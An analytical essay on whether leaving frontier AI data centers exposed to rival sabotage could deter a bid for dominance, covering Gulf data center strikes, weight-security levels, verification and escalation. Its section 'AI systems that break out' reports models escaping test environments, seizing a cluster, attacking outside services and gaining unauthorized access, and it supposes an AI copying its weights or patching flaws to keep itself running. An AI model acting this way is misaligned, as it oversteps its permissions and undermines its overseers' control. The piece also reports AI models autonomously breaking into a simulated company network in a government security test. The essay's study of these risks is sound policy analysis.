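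Abecassis also reports on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players act out decisions in an AI race. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept progressing, but more slowly. He had not yet come across a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits the sample is small. The outcomes also partly reflect what the players and organizers already believed about sabotage, so they are weak evidence about what would happen to a real data center.

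Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to any plan for disabling a whole country's AI industry. But MAIM's supporters have in mind a single project at a few sites, so the objection matters to their plan only if many other sites could take over the work.

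### The strikes on Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, early in the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organizations. The company described structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

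AWS divides each region into "availability zones" with separate buildings and power supplies, so that an accident in one doesn't affect the others. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual backup arrangements failed because several sites were damaged at the same time. Engineers had planned for fires and power cuts, which rarely hit two sites together, but an enemy can choose to attack several at once.

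In mid-September, more than six months after the first attack, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its Emirati zones (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Its Bahrain region was also effectively offline. The company was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for reopening. The Bahrain outage is weaker evidence of what a single drone can do, because cruise missiles hit the site again months after the first attack, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

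Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings. AWS said they had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. The strikes support both sides of the argument, because fairly cheap weapons put large data centers out of use for over half a year, but most of the work running there continued elsewhere.

A frontier AI project would probably be harder to move to another region than a bank's systems, which need only a small share of the machines there. A developer that lost its main training site would need thousands of the newest chips at once. One of Amazon's business partners told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. The Gulf sites, however, were within easy range of Iranian drones, and Iran was already at war when it attacked them. Data centers in Texas or Guizhou are much farther from any major enemy, and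 an attack on them could start a war between nuclear powers.

A delay can be enough if the rival uses the time to catch up. A leader with a six-month advantage, roughly Wildeford and Delaney's estimate for the United States, would lose it if its main site closed for that long and it couldn't move the work, even if the project later recovered completely. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim much more than this, since they expect a stalemate that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence". But holding a rival back for years would take repeated attacks, and the owner would learn from each one. If both sides were sabotaging each other, as in the exercises Abecassis describes, the gap between them might not close.

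### Burial, dispersal and orbit

Even if sabotage would work today, a state might later be able to protect its AI projects from it. Hendrycks and colleagues are most confident about burying data centers, which they consider close to impractical for a project large enough to seek dominance. They estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, adding several years, and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is much harder than cooling a small bunker, and enlarging the site would be prohibitively difficult if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Even underground, the machines could still be reached by insiders and hackers.

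Cost is a weaker obstacle to building underground than it seemed when they wrote. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, according to Haranas. A government that believed its survival was at stake could find a similar sum. Construction time is a bigger obstacle. If a surface site takes two years, an underground one would take six to ten, and a state that started now would have to guess how much power and cooling its AI projects would need in the 2030s.

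Some governments may shelter their data centers anyway, for reasons unrelated to a race for superintelligence. Officials in the Emirates began considering underground data centers after the Iranian strikes, according to Tom's Hardware. The Emirates have no obvious prospect of dominating the world with AI, but they do face missile attacks from a neighbor.

Dispersal takes less time because a state can use buildings it already has. But chips working on the same training run have to exchange results constantly, and links between distant sites are slower than those inside a building. Researchers have found ways to reduce this traffic. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips trains separately for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. Microsoft's linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia show that companies already have commercial reasons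 to spread a run over long distances. A project that can run in two places is still easy to find, but destroying one building would no longer end it.

Companies are also testing data centers in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025, and Google announced that month that it planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. These projects are far smaller than a frontier training site. Satellites also make poor shelters, because other countries can track them and several have tested weapons that destroy them. A state that wanted to stay exposed to attack might prefer orbit to land, since an attack would kill nobody on the ground. But a data center made of thousands of small satellites would give an attacker thousands of targets, and the debris from destroying them would endanger other satellites.

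### Smaller training runs

Better training methods could reduce a project's exposure to attack more than any shelter, because the project would need fewer chips. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and public estimates of the computing power used to train them had typically been too high.

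At the chip speeds assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, such a project could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months with about 13,000 H100 chips, which would cost about $400 million at 2025 prices. Each chip draws around 700 watts, or perhaps twice that with its share of servers and cooling, so the site would need about 18 megawatts. Project Jupiter, a campus planned in New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI's Stargate program, is supposed to have 2,500 megawatts, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). The smaller site would use less than a hundredth of that.

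If any one of many ordinary data centers could finish a training run, an attacker would have to disable all of them. Suppose there are seven such sites, and an attack on each has an independent 90% chance of success. The chance of disabling all seven is 48%, which in the worked example would be just low enough for the leader to make its bid.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, forum commenter backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models probably used more than 10²⁶ operations.

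Kaplan's figures also cover only the training of the models that Anthropic released, not the experiments, many of them failures, that researchers ran to learn how to train them. An automated research loop would need still more chips to run thousands of artificial researchers and test their ideas. Kaplan thinks computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A hidden site with 13,000 chips might therefore be able to copy a known method but not win a race to invent the next one. For now, stopping the research program looks easier than preventing someone from repeating its results.

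### Cutting the power

MAIM's supporters often mention the power supply as a gentler target than the data center itself. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, gives reasons to doubt that attacking the power supply would work quickly. It cites two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

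Backup power can keep a great deal of computing running. In February 2025 a high-voltage line in Virginia malfunctioned, and about 40 data centers switched to backup power at once. They had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in MishTalk's *A New Threat to the Grid, a Sudden Drop in Demand*. That summer a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, left data centers on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

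Some developers plan to rely on the grid even less. Axios cites a count of 12 American projects, with a combined announced capacity of 10.6 gigawatts, that would use on-site power as their main supply so they can open sooner than the local utility would allow. This makes them less dependent on the grid, but their generators need fuel. New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter in July 2026, which could contribute to a delay of years. Later that month, a small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and had to run on diesel. A site can run on diesel only while its owner can get more, so an attack on the power supply that lasted weeks could still close it.

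Colgan and colleagues asked whether American officials could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, which is a different problem from foreign sabotage. They concluded that neither federal nor state authorities could do so both quickly and legally. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic option would be to go to court. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the obstacle is mainly legal, because the rules for the grid were not written with such an emergency in mind.

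Beijing might be willing to leave a dangerous American project alone if it trusted Washington to shut the project down in an emergency. Washington cannot currently promise to do that quickly by cutting the electricity. A clear emergency law would make the project easier to stop without making it easier for a foreign power to attack.

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so, according to the report, the sites that could run one are "more numerous, smaller and less visible". Cutting the power probably won't stop a system that can copy itself to other computers faster than officials can find it. Saboteurs therefore have their best chance during training, and leaving a few large sites exposed is much less useful afterward.

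### Attacks through computer networks

A buried or scattered project still has employees, software and, usually, some connection to other computers. Recent tests suggest that AI is making it much cheaper to attack a project through any of these. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in December 2026, describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run.

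The institute calls this network Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls than the networks in the institute's earlier tests, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. In the quickest of its 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. Eight months earlier, in April, the institute had reported the first success by any model against a small and weakly defended network.

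The test was easier than a real operation in several ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such tasks, a setup error gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching the network. A company guarding a frontier project would have people and software looking for intruders day and night, and could disconnect machines as soon as it detected an intruder. Getting into a network is also easier than keeping a training run from recovering. If the engineers have a clean saved copy and intact chips, an intruder who ruins the current run sets them back only days or weeks.

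Still, the result weakens the idea that a state could protect its projects from sabotage by burying them, since burial doesn't protect against software flaws. The same AI systems can also help the defender find and repair flaws before anyone else finds them, and the leading state will have the better systems. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through a network that its successors always got through. A rival whose best model is one generation behind may likewise face a network that only the leader's AI could break into.

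### What a rival could see

Exposure can serve as a commitment only if both the rival and the leader know that the project is still open to attack. A weakness that only the rival has discovered would help it sabotage the project but would not discourage the leader from making a bid, because the leader would think its project was safe.

Some forms of protection are easy to notice. Others leave no outward sign:

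| Change that makes a project harder to stop | What a rival could see from outside | What a closer check would take |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a data center underground | Years of digging, followed by power lines and cooling equipment | Satellite images may be enough |
| Installing interceptors | Launchers and radars, though not always what they are meant to protect | Agreed limits on air defenses near declared sites |
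| Spreading a training run over more sites | The buildings, but not which of them are working together | Records of chip use and network traffic |
| Building a secret site | Possibly its heat, power use or construction | A count of chips from the factory onward, and visits to suspicious buildings |
| Repairing a software flaw | Nothing | Another attempt to break in |
| Hiding a copy of the weights | Nothing | No practical check exists |

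The entries at the top of the table resemble the large radars that satellites could count under the ABM Treaty. The ones at the bottom have no good Cold War counterpart. Companies fix software flaws every week to keep out ordinary criminals, and nobody would expect them to stop. If a rival revealed which flaw it planned to use, the owner would fix it. If the owner revealed its own flaws to prove it was still exposed, the rival could use them to steal the model. So each side has a reason to keep what it knows about these flaws secret, and neither can use them to reassure the other.

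This is awkward for MAIM, which favors covert sabotage and cyberattacks over missiles. The exposure a rival can verify is mostly physical, such as a few large buildings above ground with no interceptors around them. A state could prove that its data centers were open to missiles without being able to prove that they were open to hackers. Sabotage and cyberattacks might still work, but neither side could be sure, so both would have to rely on the threat of missile strikes, the option they least wanted to use.

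A rival could tolerate some uncertainty about hidden copies of a model's weights if it were confident about the number and location of its opponent's chips. Inspectors could never rule out a hidden copy, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. But the copy is useless without chips to run it on, and continuing its training takes a lot of them. Chips are also easier to count than files because they come from so few factories.

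A battery of interceptor missiles next to a data center might be meant to protect the data center, a nearby air base or a city. A nationwide system such as Golden Dome would cover AI projects even if nobody had designed it for them. A rival could therefore see these defenses and still be unable to tell whether their owner was preparing a bid for dominance.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

The hardest claim to verify is that there is no secret site. Daley compares AI verification with the talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit in person. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt and spying each government would accept, rather than a technical calculation. The treaty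 signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

Daley considers a fairly modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Companies would keep records they could not alter unnoticed, and a joint technical body would compare these with the number of chips each country had. He says a state could evade the agreement by hiding a cluster of chips, by splitting a run among companies or countries so that no part looked large, or by finding a more efficient method and getting a dangerous model from a run small enough to be legal. The same tricks would defeat a promise to stay open to attack, because each lets the real project continue after an attack on the known sites.

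More access would reduce the doubt but would also reveal more secrets. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the inspections that prove compliance also show an enemy where to strike. This would be less of a problem under an agreement to stay exposed, since each side would want the other to know where its large sites were and that they were undefended.

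Even so, the owner would have many secrets to protect. A single cluster may serve customers, train new models and run programs for the armed forces or intelligence agencies. To find out whether a site was part of a larger training run, inspectors would have to examine its network traffic and chip use. From that, they might learn how its owner trains models, which military programs depend on the site and how quickly the country could mobilize more computing power. As AI improves, inspectors will be able to use it to extract more secrets from these records, including records collected years earlier.

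Daley wants monitoring equipment that reports only whether a site is complying and lets the owner check what else it has collected, a property he calls "filterability". Researchers have measured and reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that such methods would work against a determined state.

He also warns that opponents of an agreement can always demand more certainty. During the test ban talks, they pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible but, as supporters stressed, difficult to do without leaving other evidence. The science did not settle how much risk was acceptable. Opponents of an AI agreement could make the same argument about a hidden copy of the weights. No inspection can rule one out, so they will always be able to call the agreement unverifiable.

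Nobody can prove that a secret site doesn't exist, but a search that finds nothing is evidence against one. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader has a secret site, and each round of inspections has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. The rival should lower its estimate to about 11% after one round that finds nothing, and to about 3% after three.

Daley would settle for making important violations "detectable early enough to answer". In the worked example, the leader held back only when its bid was more likely than not to be stopped. This suggests that if an attack on a known site works 70% of the time, the rival would need at least a 71% chance of finding a secret site before the work there was finished. Finding it later would help little, because the owner could already have copied the finished model.

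That target will get harder to meet as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, the rate cited in MIRI's draft treaty, a model that takes 13,000 H100s three months to train today could be trained in the same time on about 1,400 of them two years from now. Those chips would need roughly two megawatts, and inspectors would have to check many ordinary buildings to find them.

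## Whether exposure can be limited to rival states

Giving up missile defense in 1972 did not help criminals or terrorists, because they had no intercontinental missiles. But anyone who finds a weakness in a computer system can use it, and Anthropic (2026), announcing a program to help defenders, wrote that finding such weaknesses is easier than ever. A state that leaves its AI projects open to a rival therefore has to consider who else could get in. Its worst loss would probably be the model weights, since a terrorist group that copied them could remove the safeguards and use the model unsupervised.

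### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, sorted attackers by skill and resources, and set cumulative levels of protection, one for each group.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication and basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
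| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Strict limits on access to the weights, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, and eight independent layers |

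At SL5, even employees with approved access could not take large amounts of data out of the room. The developer would make its own software and hardware or buy them from an extremely reliable source. In 2024 RAND judged that this level could not yet be achieved, and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

A nonprofit called the SL5 Task Force is trying to make it possible to protect AI models' weights from an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", closed-off areas of a network that has no outside connections. They want AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. They don't yet know whether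 private background checks are good enough, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an enemy has poisoned.

Protecting finished models looks easier than protecting training. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proven technology is already good enough to build sites that protect models from advanced states while running them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, quotes RAND estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a trial site and $277 million to $345 million for a larger one. But IFP also warns that AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced state-backed attackers from stealing model weights.

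### Advice to stop short of SL5

People who fear Chinese spies want SL5, but it could undermine a standoff that depends on sabotage. Delaney includes not pursuing SL5 in a list of policies for anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. Without SL5, rivals could see more of each other's projects and mount more effective cyberattacks on them, so they would have less need for missiles. His opposite list, for people who prefer the race, includes hardening data centers. He sets out what each preference implies without endorsing the advice.

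Hendrycks and colleagues want fairly strong security for a different reason. They worry about terrorists, and about insiders who would release the weights because they believe everyone should have them. They consider a public release potentially far worse than theft by a superpower, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. But they oppose trying to keep out the most capable states, because it could take years of extreme focus and would drive away foreign researchers. They note that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

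In theory, these two goals are compatible. SL3 covers both terrorists and disgruntled insiders, so a state could build to that level and stop. It could still repair every flaw it found, and would forgo only the isolated network and the additional layers.

SL3 may be the wrong level to stop at, however. RAND describes SL4 as protection against the kind of operation top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 times a year. A project at SL3 would therefore be open to many of the world's intelligence agencies as well as its main rival. At SL4 it would be open mainly to the few operations that the strongest states care about most, which would surely include stopping a bid for dominance. Delaney's advice allows this because it rules out only SL5. But SL4 would also block much of the routine spying that a rival needs to find out whether a bid has begun.

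It is also uncertain whether any security level would let in only a superpower. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, in which case a government couldn't keep terrorists out without keeping its rival out too. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state, in which case SL5 would leave the project exposed anyway and there is little reason to forgo it. RAND also listed 38 ways to steal weights and judged that only eight were feasible for states but probably not for criminals or terrorists. States are better at the other 30 as well, but a developer that defended properly against those would leave its rival with far fewer methods.

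A promise to forgo SL5 would be easier to check than a promise to leave software flaws unfixed, because the buildings and specialized chips SL5 requires take years to prepare. But a company that met the task force's goal would always be six months from reaching SL5. The ABM Treaty dealt with a similar problem by banning even "a base" for a nationwide defense. An agreement on AI security would probably have to ban some of the preparations for SL5, including some that companies want for protection against ordinary theft.

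### Who else can get in

RAND's levels depend on states being more skilled than other attackers, and AI is narrowing that gap. In the British test described earlier, an AI model broke into a simulated company network for about $50. In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered the business systems of a leading AI developer.

The agents found ways into the sales, personnel and IT systems of the developer, Anthropic, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), citing a Washington Post report, says they got in through flaws in other companies' software and reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and workplace messages on Slack. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had seen a limited amount of internal information, but said they had not compromised its model weights,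 source code or users' conversations. It also said its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accused the startup of exaggerating the national security implications.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to spy on AI developers by reading this kind of internal message. A small startup gained access to such messages in half a day, so a developer that leaves them open to Chinese spies is probably leaving them open to many other people. More encouragingly, the weights stayed safe, which suggests that a company can protect them much better than its offices. But this is little evidence of whether they would stay safe from a state, which could keep trying for years.

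A weakness that only one government knows about may not stay secret. The US National Security Agency found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for its own operations. After the agency's method of exploiting it leaked, hackers built the method into the WannaCry ransomware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries in 2017, according to figures RAND cites. A rival that collected ways into American AI projects would also have to keep them from leaking.

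Stolen weights create the same difficulty. If China copies an American model, terrorists can try to steal it from either the American company or China. If each holder of the weights has an independent 5% chance per year of losing them to terrorists, the chance that at least one of three holders does so is about 14% per year. Exposure to theft by a rival therefore weakens nonproliferation even if the original owner keeps every terrorist out.

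### Guarding the weights and leaving the building open

One way to reconcile the two goals is to protect the weights from theft while leaving the building and its power supply open to attack. RAND's 2024 security levels cover only theft, so a data center could in principle reach SL5 and still have no defense against a missile. The task force's draft also covers sabotage, but its building requirements depend on whether the operator wants protection from theft alone or from sabotage as well.

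Some measures against theft would make a project easier to destroy. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each weight enclave to a single building and have staff carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. They warn that this might make training a model across distant sites infeasible. A government that followed these rules might then be unable to protect its project from attack by spreading it out.

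Limits on how fast data can leave are even more selective. If the hardware lets out only one megabit per second, copying a two-terabyte model takes about six months. A command that corrupts a training run may be only a few kilobytes, and it travels inward, so the limit doesn't affect it. An intruder could not remotely switch off a limit built into the hardware. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether such limits would be useful and whether they would interfere with legitimate work.

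The rest of SL5 is much less selective. An isolated network keeps out saboteurs as well as thieves, and a rule that only approved code may run near the weights blocks much of the malware that could ruin the weights. A state that adopted the whole standard would lose most of its exposure to espionage and covert sabotage, the two lowest steps on MAIM's escalation ladder. Its rival could still attack power plants and cooling systems through those facilities' own networks, or use missiles.

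Delaney's advice was meant to avoid this outcome. It would also make the threat of sabotage less believable, because a rival left with only missiles would have more to lose by attacking. But the rival could at least check the remaining exposure by satellite. Inspections could replace some of the lost espionage, and IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data center.

Protecting the weights would also stop a rival from keeping pace by stealing them. Delaney points out that if China could keep stealing American models well into a period of automated research, it might never fall far enough behind to need to attack. He adds that China might lack the computing power to compete even with the same models. IFP wants to prevent theft so that China cannot quickly erase the American lead, which IFP estimates at about eight months. A measure that kept weights from terrorists would therefore also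 help preserve the lead that worries China.

Know-how would probably continue to leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that methods for building better AI are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that an engineer can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. Leaks of this kind are fairly compatible with limiting exposure to rival states, because a country with large data centers can use a better training method to catch up, while a terrorist group without them can do little with it. This difference will shrink as training becomes cheaper.

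### AI systems that break out

An AI company's own models might also exploit its weaknesses. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face, according to IFP. Anthropic's model Claude gained unauthorized access to the systems of three other organizations during testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*.

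Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI system that turns against its developer as a kind of insider, and find that defending against it takes substantially the same measures as defending against hostile states. An isolated network contains the model as well as keeping spies out, and a limit on outgoing data slows a model that tries to copy its own weights elsewhere. IFP recommends a secure government cluster partly because it would be a safer place to test such systems.

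A serious objection to forgoing SL5 altogether is that the weaknesses that let a saboteur in could also let the AI out. Supporters of MAIM want rivals to be able to stop a project partly because its builder might lose control of the AI, and these weaknesses could make that more likely. The AI might also repair the flaws that a rival was relying on, to keep itself running. Guarding the weights but leaving the building exposed avoids most of this problem, because the AI would have trouble escaping and outsiders could still destroy the machines it ran on.

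### What owners and customers would pay

A data center's owner would bear much of the cost of leaving it open to attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies underinvest in SL5 because they pay for each layer of protection while society gets most of the benefit, so it calls for government help, such as shared funding. Exposure has the same problem, since everyone would benefit from a more stable peace but the company would lose its data center if the peace failed. A government that wanted companies to accept that risk would probably have to insure them against it.

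Leaving data centers open to attack would also harm their customers. Brookings reports that Iranian state media claimed Iran had targeted Amazon's data center in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work. Amazon's other customers there had no part in that work but depended on the same buildings. Few businesses would rent space in a data center that their government had promised to leave undefended.

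A state could reduce the harm from an attack by exposing only the sites where companies develop new models and protecting the ones that serve the public. An attack would then delay the next model without interrupting the current one. Separate sites would be less efficient, because a company could no longer move chips freely between research and customers. This may matter less for companies close to automating their research, which Thiergart and colleagues expect to get more value from using their best models internally than from selling access to them. But the rival would also have to be confident that the protected sites could not take over the research, even though they would contain many of the same chips.

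## Whether exposure prevents attacks or invites them

The main objection to retained vulnerability is that a rival who can easily stop an AI project can also easily stop one by mistake. The earlier worked example avoided this problem by assuming the rival could see whether the leader was bidding for dominance. Real governments would have to guess from satellite images, intercepted messages and chip purchases, and a frightened government might guess wrong.

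### How much suspicion is enough

Let q be the rival's estimate of the chance that a bid is under way, and let p again be the chance that an attack would stop it. An attack costs the rival 20, and a successful bid costs it 80. The attack saves that 80 only if there really is a bid and the attack works, so the rival attacks when

q × p × 80 > 20

which means when q times p is above one quarter. If p is 0.9, a suspicion of 28% is enough. If p is 0.5, the rival needs 50%, and if p is 0.3 it needs 83%. The exposure that restrains the leader therefore also lowers the evidence a rival needs before striking an innocent project.

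Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the leader is making a bid, and its spies review the leader's project from time to time. Their reviews are imperfect, raising an alarm 80% of the time if there is a bid and 10% of the time if there isn't. One alarm raises the rival's suspicion from 5% to about 30%, a second in a row to 77%, and a third to 96%.

| Chance that an attack works | Suspicion needed | Alarms needed in a row | Chance of an attack on an innocent project | Chance of stopping a real bid |
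|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28% | 1 | 10% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 36% | 2 | 1% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 1% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 3 | 0.1% | 15% |

The leader holds back only if its bid would probably fail, which is true only in the top row. But in that row an innocent leader has a one in ten chance of being attacked. An innocent leader is much safer in the other rows, but there it has no reason to stay innocent.

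Better intelligence eases this trade-off. If innocent projects set off alarms 1% of the time instead of 10%, a single alarm raises the rival's suspicion to 81%. At a p of 0.7, the rival would then attack only 1% of innocent projects and stop 56% of real bids, which is enough to make the leader hold back.

Exposure should also make the rival less suspicious to begin with, because an exposed leader has less to gain by bidding. A single alarm doesn't justify an attack if the rival's initial suspicion is below 11% when p is 0.5, or below about 4.6% when p is 0.9. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 would therefore have to more than halve the rival's initial suspicion to leave an innocent project just as safe from a single alarm. Such a large drop is hard to expect from a government that may doubt whether the leader's officials understand the risk they are taking.

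The rival's fear matters at least as much as the leader's exposure. If the rival expects to lose 400 from a successful bid instead of 80, a suspicion of 6% is enough to justify an attack when p is 0.9, and 10% is enough when p is 0.5. A government that frightened might attack even a partly hardened project after one ambiguous report.

An ongoing war would also lower the threshold. Delaney suggests that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. If war reduced the extra loss from an attack from 20 to 5, the threshold would be a suspicion of 7% when p is 0.9.

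### The hair trigger

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made this objection in an essay for RAND soon after MAIM appeared. In a later article, Mazarr quotes their prediction that the two sides would watch each other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia". They warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because neither side could easily tell when the other's progress had become dangerous. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

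But a rival needs a reason to hurry before it will attack at the first alarm, and lasting exposure partly removes that reason. Suppose p is 0.9 and the rival has just had its first alarm. If it attacks immediately, its expected loss is about 22, nearly all of it from the attack itself. If it waits for another review and attacks only after a second alarm, its expected loss is about 13. Waiting is better as long as the rival expects p to stay above about 0.4.

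A rival that waits for the second alarm attacks only 1% of innocent projects. It still stops 58% of real bids, which is enough to deter the leader from making one. High exposure is therefore much less dangerous if both sides expect it to last. The worst case is a project that is easy to stop today but may not be next month, because the rival then has to act on whatever evidence it has. This assumes that a bid moves slowly enough for the rival to wait for a second alarm.

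In a critique of MAIM in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold describes a different reason to hurry. If each government expects to be attacked by the other once it looks close to superintelligence, each may decide to attack first. He calls this a "preemptive spiral".

Arnold's spiral is less convincing for AI projects than for nuclear missiles. A country that destroys its enemy's missiles on the ground removes the weapons that threaten it. If the United States wrecked China's training sites, China would still have the missiles, hackers and agents it needed to wreck American ones, and a much better reason to use them. Striking first would stop China's project but would not protect the American one. This could change if each country came to rely for its cyberattacks on AI running in the data centers where it trains its models. Destroying those data centers would then disarm the enemy as well as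 slow its research, and the spiral would be a serious danger.

### What a rival could misread

Arnold identifies four reasons why governments might misjudge each other's progress. The most basic is that they would watch chips, computing power and data centers, which are fairly easy to count, and could miss progress that comes from new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

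Progress may also come in bursts that end before analysts understand them. The work is spread over many organizations, including at least a dozen American laboratories by Arnold's count. The spying needed to track this work could itself cause a crisis, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too. A government that feared sabotage would also have reason to spread false information to make its projects look less advanced.

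These problems can cause errors in either direction. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. They might also fail to notice a new model design that gives China superintelligence first. The DeepSeek surprise was closer to the second kind of error, and it did not lead to an attack. It is good evidence that governments can miss an advance, but little evidence of whether they would start a war over an advance that hadn't happened.

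Arnold thinks China can probably spy on American laboratories more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, because American laboratories have poor security and China's political system is closed. He worries that this puts the United States at a disadvantage. But if the United States is ahead, this imbalance is more stable than the reverse, because China would be the one deciding whether to attack, and good sources inside American companies should give it fewer false alarms. If the companies improved their security, Chinese analysts would have to rely more on counting buildings and chips, the evidence Arnold trusts least.

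False information also affects an honest leader. A leader would describe its work as harmless whether it was keeping its word or making a secret bid, and a rival that knows this will discount the claim either way. Repeating the claim won't help an honest government. It has to let the rival check something that a cheating government would want to hide.

### Seven differences from nuclear deterrence

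Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work, and ask whether MAIM has them.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Their view of MAIM |
|---|---|
| A launch is a clear red line | Missing, because a leader can approach superintelligence in small steps |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Missing, because projects may be hidden and their abilities hard to judge |
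| The victim knows who attacked | Missing, because AI could imitate another country's methods |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Uncertain, because nobody knows what advanced AI attacks will be like |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Uncertain, because owners can rebuild or move their projects |
| The weapons are hard to lose control of | Uncertain, because advanced AI might escape its owners |
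| Both sides understand the situation | Missing, because governments do not yet think in these terms |

MAIM's supporters can fairly answer the objection about identifying and punishing attackers, since the threat is to stop a project rather than avenge an attack. The missing red line, poor visibility and lack of shared understanding are harder to dismiss. Each makes a government more likely to see a bid for AI dominance in what its rival considers ordinary business.

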